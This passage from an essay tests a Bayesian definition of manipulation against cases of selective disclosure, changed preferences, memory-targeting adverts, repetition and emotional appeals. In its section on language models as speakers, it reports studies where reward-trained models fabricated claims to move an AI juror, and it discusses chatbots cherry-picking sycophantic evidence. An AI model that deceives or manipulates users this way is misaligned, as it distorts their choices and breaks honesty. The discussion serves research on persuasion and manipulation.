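A strategic Bayesian asks why he said "1 or 4", since he could have said "4" if that were the state. In states 3 and 4 he can prove that the gamble beats the sure option, so she can treat any message that doesn't prove this as a sign of one of the other four states, where the gamble always pays less than 2. She gambles only when he has shown that the state is 3 or 4, and her average payoff is 3.

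Little explains the general argument, known as *unravelling*. Suppose a speaker's news can be anywhere from 0 to 1, all values equally likely, and he stays silent if it is below 1/2. A listener who hears nothing then expects the news to be 1/4 on average, so a speaker whose news is 0.4 gains by revealing it. Listeners then expect even worse news from a silent speaker, and the process continues until he has nothing to gain by hiding anything. But, as with the third check that the customer never heard about, a listener who thinks she is talking to a neutral adviser has no reason to read anything into "1 or 4".

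### False priors

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor and judge share a prior. Suppose only 30% of defendants are guilty but the judge believes that 60% are. She convicts by default, so the prosecutor does best by not investigating. She then convicts everyone and is wrong 70% of the time, even though she makes no mistake in updating.

A speaker can also use true information to exploit a false belief. Suppose a shopper expects one washing machine to last 12 years and another, at the same price, to last 11, when they actually last 8 and 6. The seller earns a higher commission on the worse machine, so he shows her accurate data on the better one. She correctly lowers her estimate for it to 8 years and buys the other machine. The only belief he changed is now more accurate, but she has made a worse purchase. A literal Bayesian would have done the same, and so would a strategic one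 who did not know about the commission. Tarsney's account does count this as manipulation, because a shopper with all the public information would have bought the better machine.

Little's survey suggests that such cases matter outside the shop. A rational listener's belief must on average stay at her prior, so no speaker can expect to push it steadily in one direction. But several studies find that watching Fox News makes Americans more conservative, and Little regards such lasting shifts as a puzzle for the standard models. One simple explanation, which some evidence supports, is that viewers don't allow enough for the channel's slant. Viewers who know about the slant would then be departing from Bayes' rule, while those who don't would have a false prior. The Bayesian definition counts only the first case as manipulation, although the channel's influence may be the same in both.

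### Changed wants

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the speaker cannot change the listener's payoffs. Real speakers often try to. Earlier, the customer with a rattling machine declined a warranty priced at 80 because she put the risk of failure at 31% and a failure would cost her 200. Suppose a chatbot spends some months encouraging her to dread surprise bills, until she would pay 100 to avoid the shock of one. A failure would now cost her the equivalent of 300, so the warranty is worth buying if the risk is above 27%, and she buys it without having made any mistake about probability.

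As with the customer frightened by flooded kitchens, whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether the Bayesian counterpart has the person's old wants or her new ones. If the counterpart has the new ones, the definition never counts changing what someone wants as manipulation. If it has the old ones, the definition counts what the chatbot did as manipulation, but also what a friend does by taking someone to her first opera and leaving her wanting to go again.

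A defender of the definition could treat some wants as beliefs about what one will enjoy. The evening at the opera would then be evidence, and a Bayesian counterpart who had been there would also learn that she likes opera. That seems right for tastes people discover by trying things, but the chatbot hasn't shown the customer that surprise bills are worse than she thought. To count cases like the chatbot's as manipulation but not cases like the friend's, the definition would need a theory of which changes in wants are acceptable, and Bayes' rule does not provide one.

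### Selective recall

In *Memory Manipulation*, the economist Benson Leung models a speaker who changes how likely a listener is to recall things she has already seen. The listener uses Bayes' rule and knows what the speaker is doing. In the simplest version, she has one memory. Suppose it is of a good or bad experience with a brand that she initially thinks is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Reliable brands give good experiences 80% of the time and unreliable ones 20%. She normally recalls the experience half the time, but an advertisement raises this to 90% if the experience was good and lowers it to 10% if it was bad.

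| She recalls | How often, without the advertisement | Belief that the brand is reliable | How often, with it | Belief that the brand is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good experience | 25% | 80% | 45% | 80% |
| A bad experience | 25% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 26% |

Recalling nothing is now bad news, because the advertisement would probably have reminded her of any good experience. Her average belief is still 50%, as it must be for a Bayesian. If the price is so high that she buys only when she is 80% sure, the advertisement raises the seller's sales from 25% to 45%. If she would buy when she is only 50% sure, it cuts his sales from 75% to 45%. Leung shows more generally that a monopolist prefers to manipulate recall when prices are high enough.

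Leung finds that the manipulation backfires on people with few memories, but can make people with a great many nearly certain of something false. Suppose the number of experiences customers have had with the brand follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of five. One customer has had 50, and the brand is unreliable, so typically 10 were good and 40 bad. With the advertisement, she recalls 9 good ones and 4 bad ones. She allows for forgetting, but only as much as she would expect of an average customer, and ends up about 99% sure that the brand is reliable.

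This result is narrow. With these figures, the advertisement typically misleads only people with more than about 17 experiences, over three times the average. The customer would also see through it if she knew she had had 50 experiences, because forgetting 37 of them would strongly suggest that she had had bad ones. Leung notes that the result may not hold if the number of memories varies much more widely than a Poisson distribution allows.

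Whether the Bayesian definition counts the advertisement as manipulation depends on what "the same evidence" means, which could be what the customer recalls or everything she has experienced. A Bayesian with only the memories she recalls would agree with her, but one with all 50 would not, and the advertisement would then count as manipulation. Using all 50 memories is better when the speaker interfered with her recall, although it makes the definition harder to apply.

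### Sound reasons with others left out

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that a speaker can manipulate someone using only sound reasons for a conclusion he believes. He calls this *rational manipulation* and gives five conditions:

1. The speaker is trying to persuade the listener of something.
2. He believes it and thinks it is rationally justified.
3. He knows a true fact that he suspects she would treat as important evidence against it.
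4. He deliberately leaves the fact out because he worries that it would mislead her.
5. She has no compelling reason to expect him to leave it out.

A friend who repairs washing machines could meet all five. He rightly thinks that the customer should decline the warranty on her rattling machine. He also knows that 8 in 10 failed machines had rattled, and that she would take this to mean an 80% risk of failure. So he gives her several good reasons to decline and doesn't mention the figure. Her Bayesian counterpart would also decline given all the evidence, so he hasn't manipulated her according to the outcome test. By the measure of degree, he has probably spared her a large error.

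Breakey thinks the friend wrongs her by disrespecting her autonomy. She presumably wanted to decide on all the evidence she would find relevant, and never agreed to let him select it for her. The friend also assumes that she reasons badly and does the reasoning for her without her noticing, so her choice is less her own. His method works only while she is unaware of it. It also has a practical drawback, because when a seller eventually tells her the figure she will have no answer to it, and she may stop trusting her friend. He could have told her the figure and explained the base rate.

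Breakey rejects the objection that the listener is responsible for checking what she hears, because she doesn't know what is missing and because lying is wrong even when the victim could have looked up the truth. He accepts that good consequences might justify rational manipulation in rare emergencies.

His conditions allow ordinary selectivity. A speaker with little time may focus on his best points, and people expect salespeople and politicians to argue for one side. Judges also tell jurors that the rules exclude some evidence. But lack of time is a weaker excuse in long or repeated conversations, like those people have with chatbots. Users also have less reason to expect a one-sided case from an assistant than from a salesman.

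### Language models as speakers

In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) studies whether a speaker with a stock of true facts can raise a listener's belief above a given level by reporting only some of them. He assumes that the listener takes the reported facts at face value. He proves that this problem is *NP-complete*, which means that checking a proposed selection is quick, but almost certainly no method can find one quickly in every case. The result concerns the hardest cases, and cherry-picking is sometimes easy. Still, it suggests that a system able to search far more combinations than a person would have an advantage.

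In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models play both speaker and listener in a version of Kamenica and Gentzkow's game, using debate topics. Stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, persuaded their listeners more and adapted how much they revealed in ways that broadly match the theory. After reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, a small model performed comparably to large ones. Forty-five people reviewed transcripts and judged that the listener model's beliefs changed in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts, which is a much looser standard than following Bayes' rule.

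Models may not keep to the honest prosecutor's rules if training rewards only the result. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey, with a language model as the juror. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction. Against a juror who started at 10%, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Some of these were not deliberate, because the models often failed to recognise that the claims were unsupported. The best remedy combined instructions on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and penalties for misconduct.

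After training, the juror's belief in these cases rose by an average of 86 points, from 10% to about 96%. A Bayesian juror who knew that the prosecutor might invent evidence would have discounted what he said, and would have expected her belief to average 10% after hearing him. The researchers assigned the 10% starting figure, and it may have been too low for these cases. If it wasn't, the juror departed from Bayes' rule, and the influence fits the definition of manipulation. So the experiment does not show that models can steer a perfect Bayesian.

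### Three replies

A defender of the Bayesian definition can accept that nobody can manipulate a perfect Bayesian. This is reasonable for the judge, who knows the method and cannot expect to lose by listening. It is much less convincing for the shopper who buys the worse machine, because she has no such protection and the seller intended the result.

Another reply is to call these cases deception and leave them to a separate rule, which a developer needs anyway to forbid lies. Franke and van Rooij describe the partial truth in their example as potentially "intended deception". This reply works for "1 or 4", and perhaps for the shopper. It doesn't work for the customer who learns to dread bills, because she believes nothing false. It also conflicts with Jones and Bergen and with Akbulut and colleagues, who class deception as a form of manipulation.

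The defender's best option is probably to add a disclosure condition, so that the listener's Bayesian counterpart knows what the speaker wants, what evidence he had and how he chose what to say. The judge's verdict stays the same, since she already knows all this. When a customer hears about two bad checks out of three, her counterpart knows about the third. When a listener hears "1 or 4", his counterpart is not misled by it. The shopper's counterpart knows what the seller knows about both machines and buys the better one. In the selective recall case, the customer already knows how the advertisement works, so her counterpart must also know how many experiences she has forgotten.

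The condition still doesn't count the friend who left out the "8 in 10" figure as manipulative, because a counterpart who knew the figure would interpret it correctly. Counting him as manipulative requires testing whether his influence would still have worked on the real listener if he had told her what he was doing. That criterion may be too strict, since it also counts a doctor as manipulative for choosing medical tests to suit a patient who under-reacts to bad news, if the patient would resent finding out.

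A developer could run both tests on a chatbot. After a conversation, a separate system would list the relevant evidence that the chatbot had but did not mention. The developer would calculate what a Bayesian should conclude from the full list, then show the list to the user and ask whether she still wants to go ahead. Neither test would detect a chatbot that had changed what she wants.

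## Does honest argument count as manipulation?

The Bayesian definition could also make the opposite mistake and count people who hide nothing as manipulators. Suppose the customer with the rattling machine already knows every figure she needs but hasn't put them together. She feels that the risk must be about 80% and is about to buy the warranty. A friend works through the calculation with her, which gives 31%. She checks each step, agrees, and decides not to buy it.

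The friend showed her what her own beliefs implied, without giving her any new facts. An ideal Bayesian would have known this already, because she is logically omniscient: under the laws of probability, a conclusion must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as she is of the sum. Real people are unsure of the digit because they have not worked it out, and they can remove that uncertainty by thinking, without any new observation. Bayes' rule deals only with uncertainty that takes new observations to remove, such as uncertainty about a coin toss that nobody has seen.

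Taken strictly, the Bayesian definition classifies the friend as a manipulator, because his sum would have had no effect on a customer who was already at 31%. The same goes for a teacher who takes a class through a geometry proof. Under the bypassing view, neither is a manipulator. The lesson is a clear case of what *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes as persuasion through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate.

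The outcome test also gives a sensible answer, because it depends only on what the counterpart ends up choosing. She would decline the warranty with or without the friend's lesson, and the real customer declines after hearing it, so the test finds no manipulation. A defender of the definition should therefore drop the strict wording, under which a message is innocent only if it would have moved the counterpart, and ask whether the message left the listener with a belief or choice the counterpart would not share.

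Even the outcome test counts some honest lessons as manipulation. Suppose the machine rattles and leaks, so the correct risk of failure is 64%. The customer ignores how rare failures are, but she also treats the signs as twice as common in failing machines when they are 16 times as common. Her mistakes nearly cancel, so she puts the risk at 67% and plans to buy the warranty, as she should. Her friend, who thinks warranties are a waste of money, correctly explains base rates to her. She fixes that mistake but not the other, lowers her estimate to 18% and doesn't buy the warranty. That is what her friend wanted, and her Bayesian counterpart would have bought it, so the test counts his explanation as manipulation.

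Uncertainty about π causes a different problem. Someone offers the customer an even-money bet that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and her friend advises her to refuse because there are ten possible digits. This is good advice for anyone who can't look the digit up. But the customer's omniscient counterpart knows the digit and takes the bet if it is a 7. The friend's advice is therefore manipulation if the digit is a 7 and innocent otherwise, even though neither the friend nor the customer knew the digit.

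### Giving a Bayesian something to learn

Philosophers and mathematicians have long tried to describe a reasoner who is rational but not omniscient. The definition might use such a reasoner in place of the omniscient one.

Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of a 1967 article, objects that the theory of personal probability would require a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He proposes, roughly, that people must be certain of a logical truth only if they know that it is one. A Bayesian counterpart held to this weaker standard refuses the bet on π and can learn from a geometry lesson.

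This counterpart is less help in the shop example. The customer doesn't know that her figures imply 31%, so her counterpart need not know it either. The friend's calculation then tells both of them something new, and it doesn't count as manipulation even under the strict definition. But the seller who says that 8 in 10 failed machines had rattled may now fool both of them too. The friend's lesson and the seller's trick depend on the same arithmetic. If the counterpart can do it, she learns nothing from the friend, and if she can't, she may fall for the seller's claim. So whatever abilities we give the counterpart, the strict wording can't count the seller's claim as manipulation without also counting the friend's lesson.

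According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners, under which probabilities may change through thought alone. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* examines a model of this type, which he calls *evolving probability*. In this model, a person who learns that a hypothesis implies some piece of evidence sets the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis to 1, then adjusts her other beliefs to fit as well as she can.

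The model doesn't determine how someone should revise beliefs that turn out to be inconsistent. Suppose the customer gives a 40% probability to a bearing being worn, and 30% to the bearing being worn *and* the drum rattling. A mechanic then shows her that, given facts about the drum she already accepts, a worn bearing must make it rattle. The two probabilities now have to be equal. She can lower the first to 30%, raise the second to 40%, or raise both to 50%. The model allows all of these, so a tester can't use it to calculate what her Bayesian counterpart would believe.

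Garber's own proposal answers a puzzle that the philosopher Clark Glymour raised about science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. If someone is already certain of a piece of evidence, Bayes' rule doesn't change the theory's probability, so old evidence could apparently never support a new theory. Garber replies that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that his theory implied the oddity. An omniscient reasoner could not make that discovery, because she would have seen the implication as soon as she thought of the theory. The customer with the rattling machine is in a similar position to Einstein, since she had all the figures and had only to see how they were connected.

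Garber therefore treats Bayesian reasoning as a hand-held calculator for one problem at a time instead of a robot that knows all of science. The reasoner treats "the theory implies the evidence" as a single statement and ignores its inner logic. She can give that statement any probability and update on it by Bayes' rule, as she would on any other fact. Garber adds one condition, that a reasoner who is certain of both the theory and the implication must also be certain of the evidence. In his example, the reasoner gives the theory a probability of 40%, the implication 40%, and the two together 30%. When she learns that the implication holds, her belief in the theory rises to 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

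This yields a usable counterpart if someone can supply the 30%, which Garber's conditions do not fix. Any figure above 16% and up to 40% would also make the discovery count in the theory's favour, and the final belief could then be 41% or complete certainty. Below 16%, it would count against the theory. A tester would have to ask the listener beforehand how likely she thought such an argument was to exist and how far it would move her. If her answers were foolish, her counterpart would hold the same foolish beliefs. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, also argues that proposals like Garber's have serious internal difficulties and can't solve Glymour's puzzle, which he thinks has an ordinary Bayesian solution. The puzzle matters little to a definition of manipulation, but faults in the model would carry over to the counterpart.

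Garrabrant and colleagues propose *logical induction*, which treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. If she gives a statement 50%, anyone can buy or sell a share in it for 50 cents, and the share pays a dollar if the statement is true. She is a logical inductor if, very roughly, no trader with a limited appetite for risk can make unlimited profits from her prices using a strategy that a computer could work out efficiently. This relaxes the standard in the Dutch book argument, which allows for bookies of unlimited cleverness. If no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give about 10% to each of them being a 7. So she would eventually refuse the even-money bet, as the customer's friend advised.

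They found an algorithm that meets this condition, but they call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and its good properties hold only in the limit or after a time for which they have poor bounds. The worse problem for judging a single conversation is that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days, so the condition alone does not determine what it should believe on a particular day.

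Someone also has to decide how limited a limited counterpart is. Suppose a chatbot gives a user a 40-step argument with a mistake at step 30, and he accepts it. A counterpart with a minute to think would accept it too, so the chatbot would not count as manipulating him, but a counterpart with a week and a good textbook would find the mistake, so the chatbot would count as manipulating him. Neither Bayes' rule nor the definition determines how much time she should have. Tarsney's condition, that she have enough time for the difficulty of the question, is sensible but vague. The omniscient counterpart works for the warranty, because anyone can check the sum, but she is unusable when the tester can't work out the answer either.

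### Correct by counting twice

The friend who explained the 31% figure passed the outcome test because his explanation led the customer to the right answer. A speaker can also lead her to that answer by less respectable means.

Suppose a shopper thinks a machine has a 10% chance of failing, then learns that it rattles and leaks. The two signs together are 16 times as common in machines that will fail, but she treats them as only four times as common. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31%, and she turns down a warranty she should buy. An hour later the shopkeeper mentions the rattle and the leak again, as though a second inspection had found them. She counts the evidence a second time, which raises her odds to 16:9, or 64%. That is the correct estimate, and she buys the warranty.

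| Times she has heard it | Her estimate | Correct estimate | Estimate of a careful listener who takes each telling as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 31% | 64% | 64% |
| Twice | 64% | 64% | 97% |
| Three times | 88% | 64% | over 99% |

The outcome test finds no manipulation after the second telling, because the customer's counterpart buys in either case. If she knows there was only one inspection, she stays at 64%, and if she believes the shopkeeper, she goes to 97%. The measure of degree depends on which case the tester assumes. In the first, the customer's error has shrunk from 33 points to nothing. In the second, the customer is still 33 points too low, and the measure would show a smaller error if the shopkeeper had misled her more.

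The simple form of the selection test classifies him as a manipulator, since he repeated himself because she under-reacts and would not notice that the evidence was old. If the test also considers what he would have done had the facts been different, the answer depends on his policy. If he stops as soon as her estimate is right, he resembles de Clippel and Zhang's doctor. If he repeats himself until she buys, the test still classifies him as a manipulator, because he would do the same with a machine that only rattles. Each telling would then double her odds, raising her estimate to 18%, then 31%, then 47%, and she would buy a warranty she should refuse.

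On the bypassing view, it hardly matters that she ended up at 64%, because the shopkeeper subverted her reason by giving her a false premise to reason from. It is less clear that he subverted it on Gorin's reading, where subversion has to stop a person's reason from serving her ends, because the repetition served hers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) singles out as particularly salient the case where an assistant subverts users' deliberation in a way they can't see and the result is likely to favour the AI, its designers or a third party. A chatbot in the shopkeeper's place would fit the first part of that description, but it is doubtful that it would fit the second, since the customer also benefits from the sale.

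A rule against lying would cover the invented inspection, but not a speaker who brings up the same signs in different words and lets her forget that she has already allowed for them. The shopkeeper could instead have honestly told her that she was giving the signs too little weight and shown her why they multiply the odds by 16. This would also have taken her from 31% to 64% without any new fact. Both the explanation and the repetition count as manipulation under the strict wording of the definition, and neither does under the outcome test or the measure of degree. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask whether the influence would still have worked if it had been disclosed. The explanation would work just as well if the shopkeeper announced what he was about to do, but the repetition would not.

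Repetition is also a poor policy for a chatbot, even a well-meaning one, because users under-react by different amounts. Someone who updates correctly but takes the repetition as new evidence would go to 97%. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* similarly concludes from de Clippel and Zhang's results that a system optimised for one assumed way of updating may not be optimal for people who update differently.

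### Weighing informal arguments

Most honest arguments outside a classroom offer evidence, although many are not logically valid. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) uses Bayes' rule to judge such arguments. It treats an argument as a claim plus evidence for it, and the argument's strength depends on how probable the claim was beforehand and how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

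Hahn and Oaksford's treatment explains why arguments of the same form can differ so much in quality. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a textbook fallacy, the argument from ignorance. "This drug is safe, because tests found no toxic effects" has the same structure but can be a good argument. Suppose a drug is as likely to be toxic as not, and a test detects 80% of toxic drugs while giving a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. A clean result raises the probability that the drug is safe from 50% to 82%. A positive result would raise the probability that it is toxic from 50% to 89%, which fits their finding that the positive argument is stronger for a wide range of real tests. Nobody has a test that would detect ghosts, so the lack of disproof is about equally likely whether or not they exist, and it shouldn't change anyone's belief in them.

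The strength of a slippery slope argument depends on how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Hahn and Oaksford compare the claim that legalising cannabis will increase heroin use with the claim that it will increase listening to reggae. Even if both effects were equally likely, only the first gives much reason for concern. They reject the argument that banning automatic weapons would be a first step to a communist state, because the chain of events is so improbable. *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) shows that circular arguments, too, have the same structure as widely accepted arguments.

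The Bayesian definition can judge an argument without banning its form. A seller might say that nobody has shown a certain model to be reliable. If nobody has looked, the remark is not evidence, and a customer who buys the warranty because of it does something her Bayesian counterpart would not. If engineers have run long trials to find such proof and failed, the same remark may properly persuade both of them. A list of forbidden tactics would have to allow or forbid the remark in both cases.

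The definition also seems unlikely to count all everyday argument as manipulation. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) reports that people in earlier experiments could clearly tell strong from weak versions of a range of informal arguments, in line with Bayesian predictions. Separate experiments would be needed to measure how much of a chatbot's persuasiveness comes from the evidence in its arguments.

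Hahn and Oaksford do not claim to have shown that Bayesian probability is a sufficient theory of argument strength, and the friend's argument to the customer shows one thing it leaves out. The customer was already certain of every figure in his sum. By Bayes' rule, evidence that a listener is already certain of cannot change her belief, so on their account his argument has no strength.

### Charm, fluency and reputation

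An honest speaker may persuade by seeming trustworthy, without offering any argument. A mechanic sincerely tells a customer that her machine will fail, and she believes him because he is likeable and talks well. One can reply, as with the mechanic who was right 99% of the time, that trusting a reliable source is good Bayesian practice. Hahn, Harris and Corner point out that people should treat medical advice from a doctor differently from advice on an anonymous blog. If they think a speaker is a liar, his claim should make them believe the opposite. In their model, what a speaker reports depends on both the truth and his reliability. In their two experiments, the effects of an argument's content and its source combined multiplicatively, as the model predicts.

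Trust can have a large effect. Suppose a competent mechanic is right about 99% of machines and an incompetent one is right about half. If the customer thinks there is a 50% chance that this mechanic is competent, his warning should raise her estimate of the chance of a breakdown from 10% to about 25%, and she should decline the warranty. If she is 90% sure that he is competent, her estimate should rise to 64%, and she should buy it.

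Whether his charm justifies the extra trust depends on how much more common it is among competent mechanics. If 9 in 10 competent mechanics talk fluently about drum bearings and only 1 in 10 incompetent ones do, hearing him talk should raise her confidence in him from 50% to 90%. If both groups talk equally well, his fluency is no evidence, and her counterpart would stay at 25%. He would then be a manipulator under the outcome test, even though he is sincere, but not under the selection test, because he didn't choose his manner for its effect on people who reason badly. Chatbots are probably closer to this second case, since a language model can write fluently whether or not it is right.

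But the customer may believe that fluent people usually know what they are talking about. If her counterpart shares this belief, the mechanic is cleared of manipulation, however wrong the belief is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations without knowing the process that generates them, shows that without restrictions on what people may believe about the source, Bayes' rule can justify a move from any belief to any other, unless one of them is a certainty. For example, the customer who went from 10% to 80% on hearing the "8 in 10" sentence reasoned perfectly if she thought the seller was 36 times as likely to use it about a machine that would fail as about a sound one. Bayes' rule cannot justify a change from complete certainty, and the participants often moved a long way from extreme beliefs when the AI contradicted them.

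The appeal to trust protects every speaker from the charge of manipulation unless something besides the listener's own opinion determines how much trust is right. The obvious candidate is the source's record. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a standard way to calculate trust from a record, which represents a person's initial trust as a number of imagined past successes and failures. Someone who starts with one of each and then sees an AI answer 9 out of 10 questions correctly has 10 successes in 12, and should expect the next answer to be right with 83% probability. People in that study under-reacted compared with this benchmark, which would make them harder to win over than ideal Bayesians, at least for an AI with a good record.

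A good record of accuracy does not help when the source adapts its evidence to the listener. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a Bayesian who tells a chatbot her hypothesis to get more evidence. The chatbot picks examples that fit the hypothesis, and she treats them as independent evidence. Even without any bias, she becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. If the customer suspects that one brand always rattles before it fails, for example, the chatbot may give her ten real cases where that happened. As with the seller's three checks, whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether she knows how the evidence was selected. If she does, she learns nothing from the ten cases, since the chatbot would have found ten for almost any suspicion. A tester judging how much trust a chatbot deserves therefore needs to know how it chooses what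 to show, as well as how often it is right.

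## Are emotional appeals manipulative?

Sellers also appeal to people's emotions. Suppose the seller shows the customer with the rattling machine a photograph of a flooded kitchen with a ruined floor, and she is frightened and buys the warranty. Unlike the customer whose screen flashed a picture too quickly to notice, she sees the photograph clearly and can ask about it.

Whether this sale is manipulative under the Bayesian definition depends on how the frightening picture affects the buyer. She may learn something from it, come to care more about avoiding a flood, or misjudge how likely one is.

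### What the photograph changed

Before she saw the photograph, the customer put the risk of failure at 31% and the cost of a failure at 200, so she declined to pay 80 for the warranty. Suppose she had counted only the repair bill, and the seller truthfully explains that one failure in ten floods the room, that a flood does another 1,000 of damage on average, and that the warranty covers it. The average cost of a failure is now 300, so going without the warranty costs her about 92 on average, and she should buy it. Her fear matches a real danger that she had left out of her estimate, and her Bayesian counterpart would also buy the warranty, so the seller has not manipulated her.

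The photograph can also be evidence about her particular machine, depending on when the seller shows it. If he shows it to everyone, her estimate of the chance of failure should stay at 31%. But suppose he shows it only when he finds a worn hose, and that among rattling machines, worn hoses are three times as common in those that will fail as in those that won't. A customer who knows this should triple her odds of failure, which raises her estimate to 57%, and buy.

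Feelings are sometimes evidence. A plumber who has dealt with hundreds of leaks may feel uneasy about a machine before he can say what is wrong, and if his unease is usually justified, his customer should take it seriously. Her own fear at the photograph isn't evidence about her machine, because the photograph would have frightened her just as much if the machine had been sound. If she reasons that anything so frightening must be likely, she is counting the photograph twice.

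Now suppose she already knew every cost, and they came to 200. The photograph makes her dread a flood so much that avoiding the distress is worth another 100 to her, and she buys the warranty. As with the customer who learned to dread surprise bills, Bayes' rule does not apply to the change in what she wants. How long the dread lasts may matter. If she still feels it a year later, the warranty suits her. If it fades by the evening, she has paid about 18 more than the warranty is worth to her for a few hours of calm.

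Critics of advertising have long worried about this kind of influence. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared the consumer to a man attacked by demons that gave him a passion "sometimes for silk shirts, sometimes for kitchenware". The philosopher Robert Arrington argues that advertising very seldom manipulates people. The Bayesian definition can't settle their disagreement, since a man with a sudden passion for silk shirts may have no false beliefs about shirts.

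The photograph can also distort her judgment. She may find a flood so easy to imagine that she raises her estimate to 50%, even though the seller shows everyone the same picture. Going without the warranty now seems to cost 100, so she buys, while her counterpart stays at 31% and declines. Or she may stop thinking about probability and buy because a flood would be terrible. In that case, the outcome test identifies the sale as manipulative, but the measure of degree does not.

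| Effect of the photograph | Her estimate | What a failure costs her | Average cost without the warranty, as she sees it | Does her counterpart buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She learns about flood damage | 31% | 300 | 92 | Yes |
| She comes to dread floods | 31% | 200, plus 100 of dread | 92 | Only if the counterpart shares the dread |
| She overestimates the risk | 50% | 200 | 100 | No |

In a real sale, all of these may happen at once. A tester could partly separate them by showing some customers the photograph and giving others the same facts in a plain sentence, then asking everyone how likely a failure is and what they would pay to prevent a flood that was certain to happen. If the photograph raises only the estimates of likelihood, it has probably distorted them. If it raises only the amounts people would pay, it has probably changed what they want. But a photograph may teach people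 something that a sentence can't, such as what a kitchen looks like after a flood, so the tester shouldn't treat every extra sale as evidence of manipulation.

### Reflection and fitting emotions

On the bypassing view, the main question is whether the customer could still think once she was afraid. Suppose the seller gives her accurate flood figures, shows her the photograph and adds that his offer ends in five minutes. Her Bayesian counterpart would buy, so the sale passes the outcome test. But the seller has used her fear to stop her from weighing the figures, and a defender of the bypassing view would probably call that manipulation. The defender would have much less to object to if the seller let her take the photograph home and think overnight, even if she still dreaded floods in the morning.

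This view seems to assume that feeling competes with reason. Many philosophers reply that an emotion can be a good response to a reason. D'Arms and Jacobson (2000), in *The Moralistic Fallacy*, call an emotion *fitting* when it presents its object accurately. Fear presents something as dangerous, so it fits a bear in the garden but not a harmless spider. An emotion can also be out of proportion, as when someone is terrified of a small risk. If a customer knows that her kitchen may well flood but feels no concern, she is arguably missing something, and a photograph that worries her may help her respond to a reason she already had.

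In one tactic on the Stanford Encyclopedia's list, Irving induces an emotion that makes a choice "seem more appropriate than it really is", so by definition the emotion doesn't fit the situation. In another, he draws Tonya's attention to something she fears and heightens the fear. Whether that is manipulation could depend on whether she was already as afraid as the situation warranted.

So we can use the idea of a fitting emotion to judge some of the changes in wants that Bayes' rule cannot. It is much less exact, since there is no formula for how much fear suits a 31% chance of losing 200. D'Arms and Jacobson also stress that whether an emotion fits is separate from whether it is good to feel. Fear fits a tightrope walker's situation, but a spectator who describes the drop to him when he is halfway across may kill him. Most people would condemn the spectator even though the fear he caused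 was fitting.

### Deserved and undeserved guilt

Suppose a woman borrowed money from her brother and promised to repay him by March. In June he tells her that he is short on rent and reminds her of her promise. She feels guilty and pays. Now suppose she had repaid him in March but forgotten. He says the same thing, knowing that she no longer owes him, and she feels the same guilt and pays again.

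Most people would say that he manipulated her only in the second version. This is because guilt is a fitting response to a broken promise but not to an invented one. Noggle's account, on which a manipulator tries to cause a faulty mental state, gives the same answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia also suggests that it may not be manipulative to make someone feel guilty if what she prefers to do is seriously immoral. Hidden influence does not explain the difference, because the sister notices the pressure both times.

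The Bayesian definition handles the true reminder well if the sister already wants to keep her promises. Her Bayesian counterpart would have paid without a reminder, so the brother has only led her to do the same. The false reminder is harder to handle, because a counterpart who has also forgotten the payment and has good reason to trust him would pay too, unless the definition includes the disclosure condition.

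Even warranted guilt can be misused. Suppose the sister repaid him in June, three months late, and two years later he brings it up to get her to lend him her car for a month. She did keep him waiting and perhaps should still regret it, but that is a very weak reason to lend him the car, and he is wrong to treat her guilt as a stronger one.

### One hungry child and millions

Charities face a version of the flooded-kitchen problem when they choose between a photograph and a statistic. The *identifiable victim effect* is a tendency to give more to help one particular person than to help a large, anonymous group. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested it by paying people five one-dollar bills for completing an unrelated survey, then giving them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old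 girl in Mali, and others had statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa.

People who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. The researchers had told some participants that people tend to respond more strongly to individuals than to statistics. These participants gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics, so the warning removed most of the difference by reducing donations to Rokia.

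In another of their experiments, people gave $2.38 when they read only about Rokia, $1.14 when they read only the statistics and $1.43 when they read both. In a later experiment, people who did some arithmetic before reading about Rokia gave on average just over half as much as people who first answered questions about feelings.

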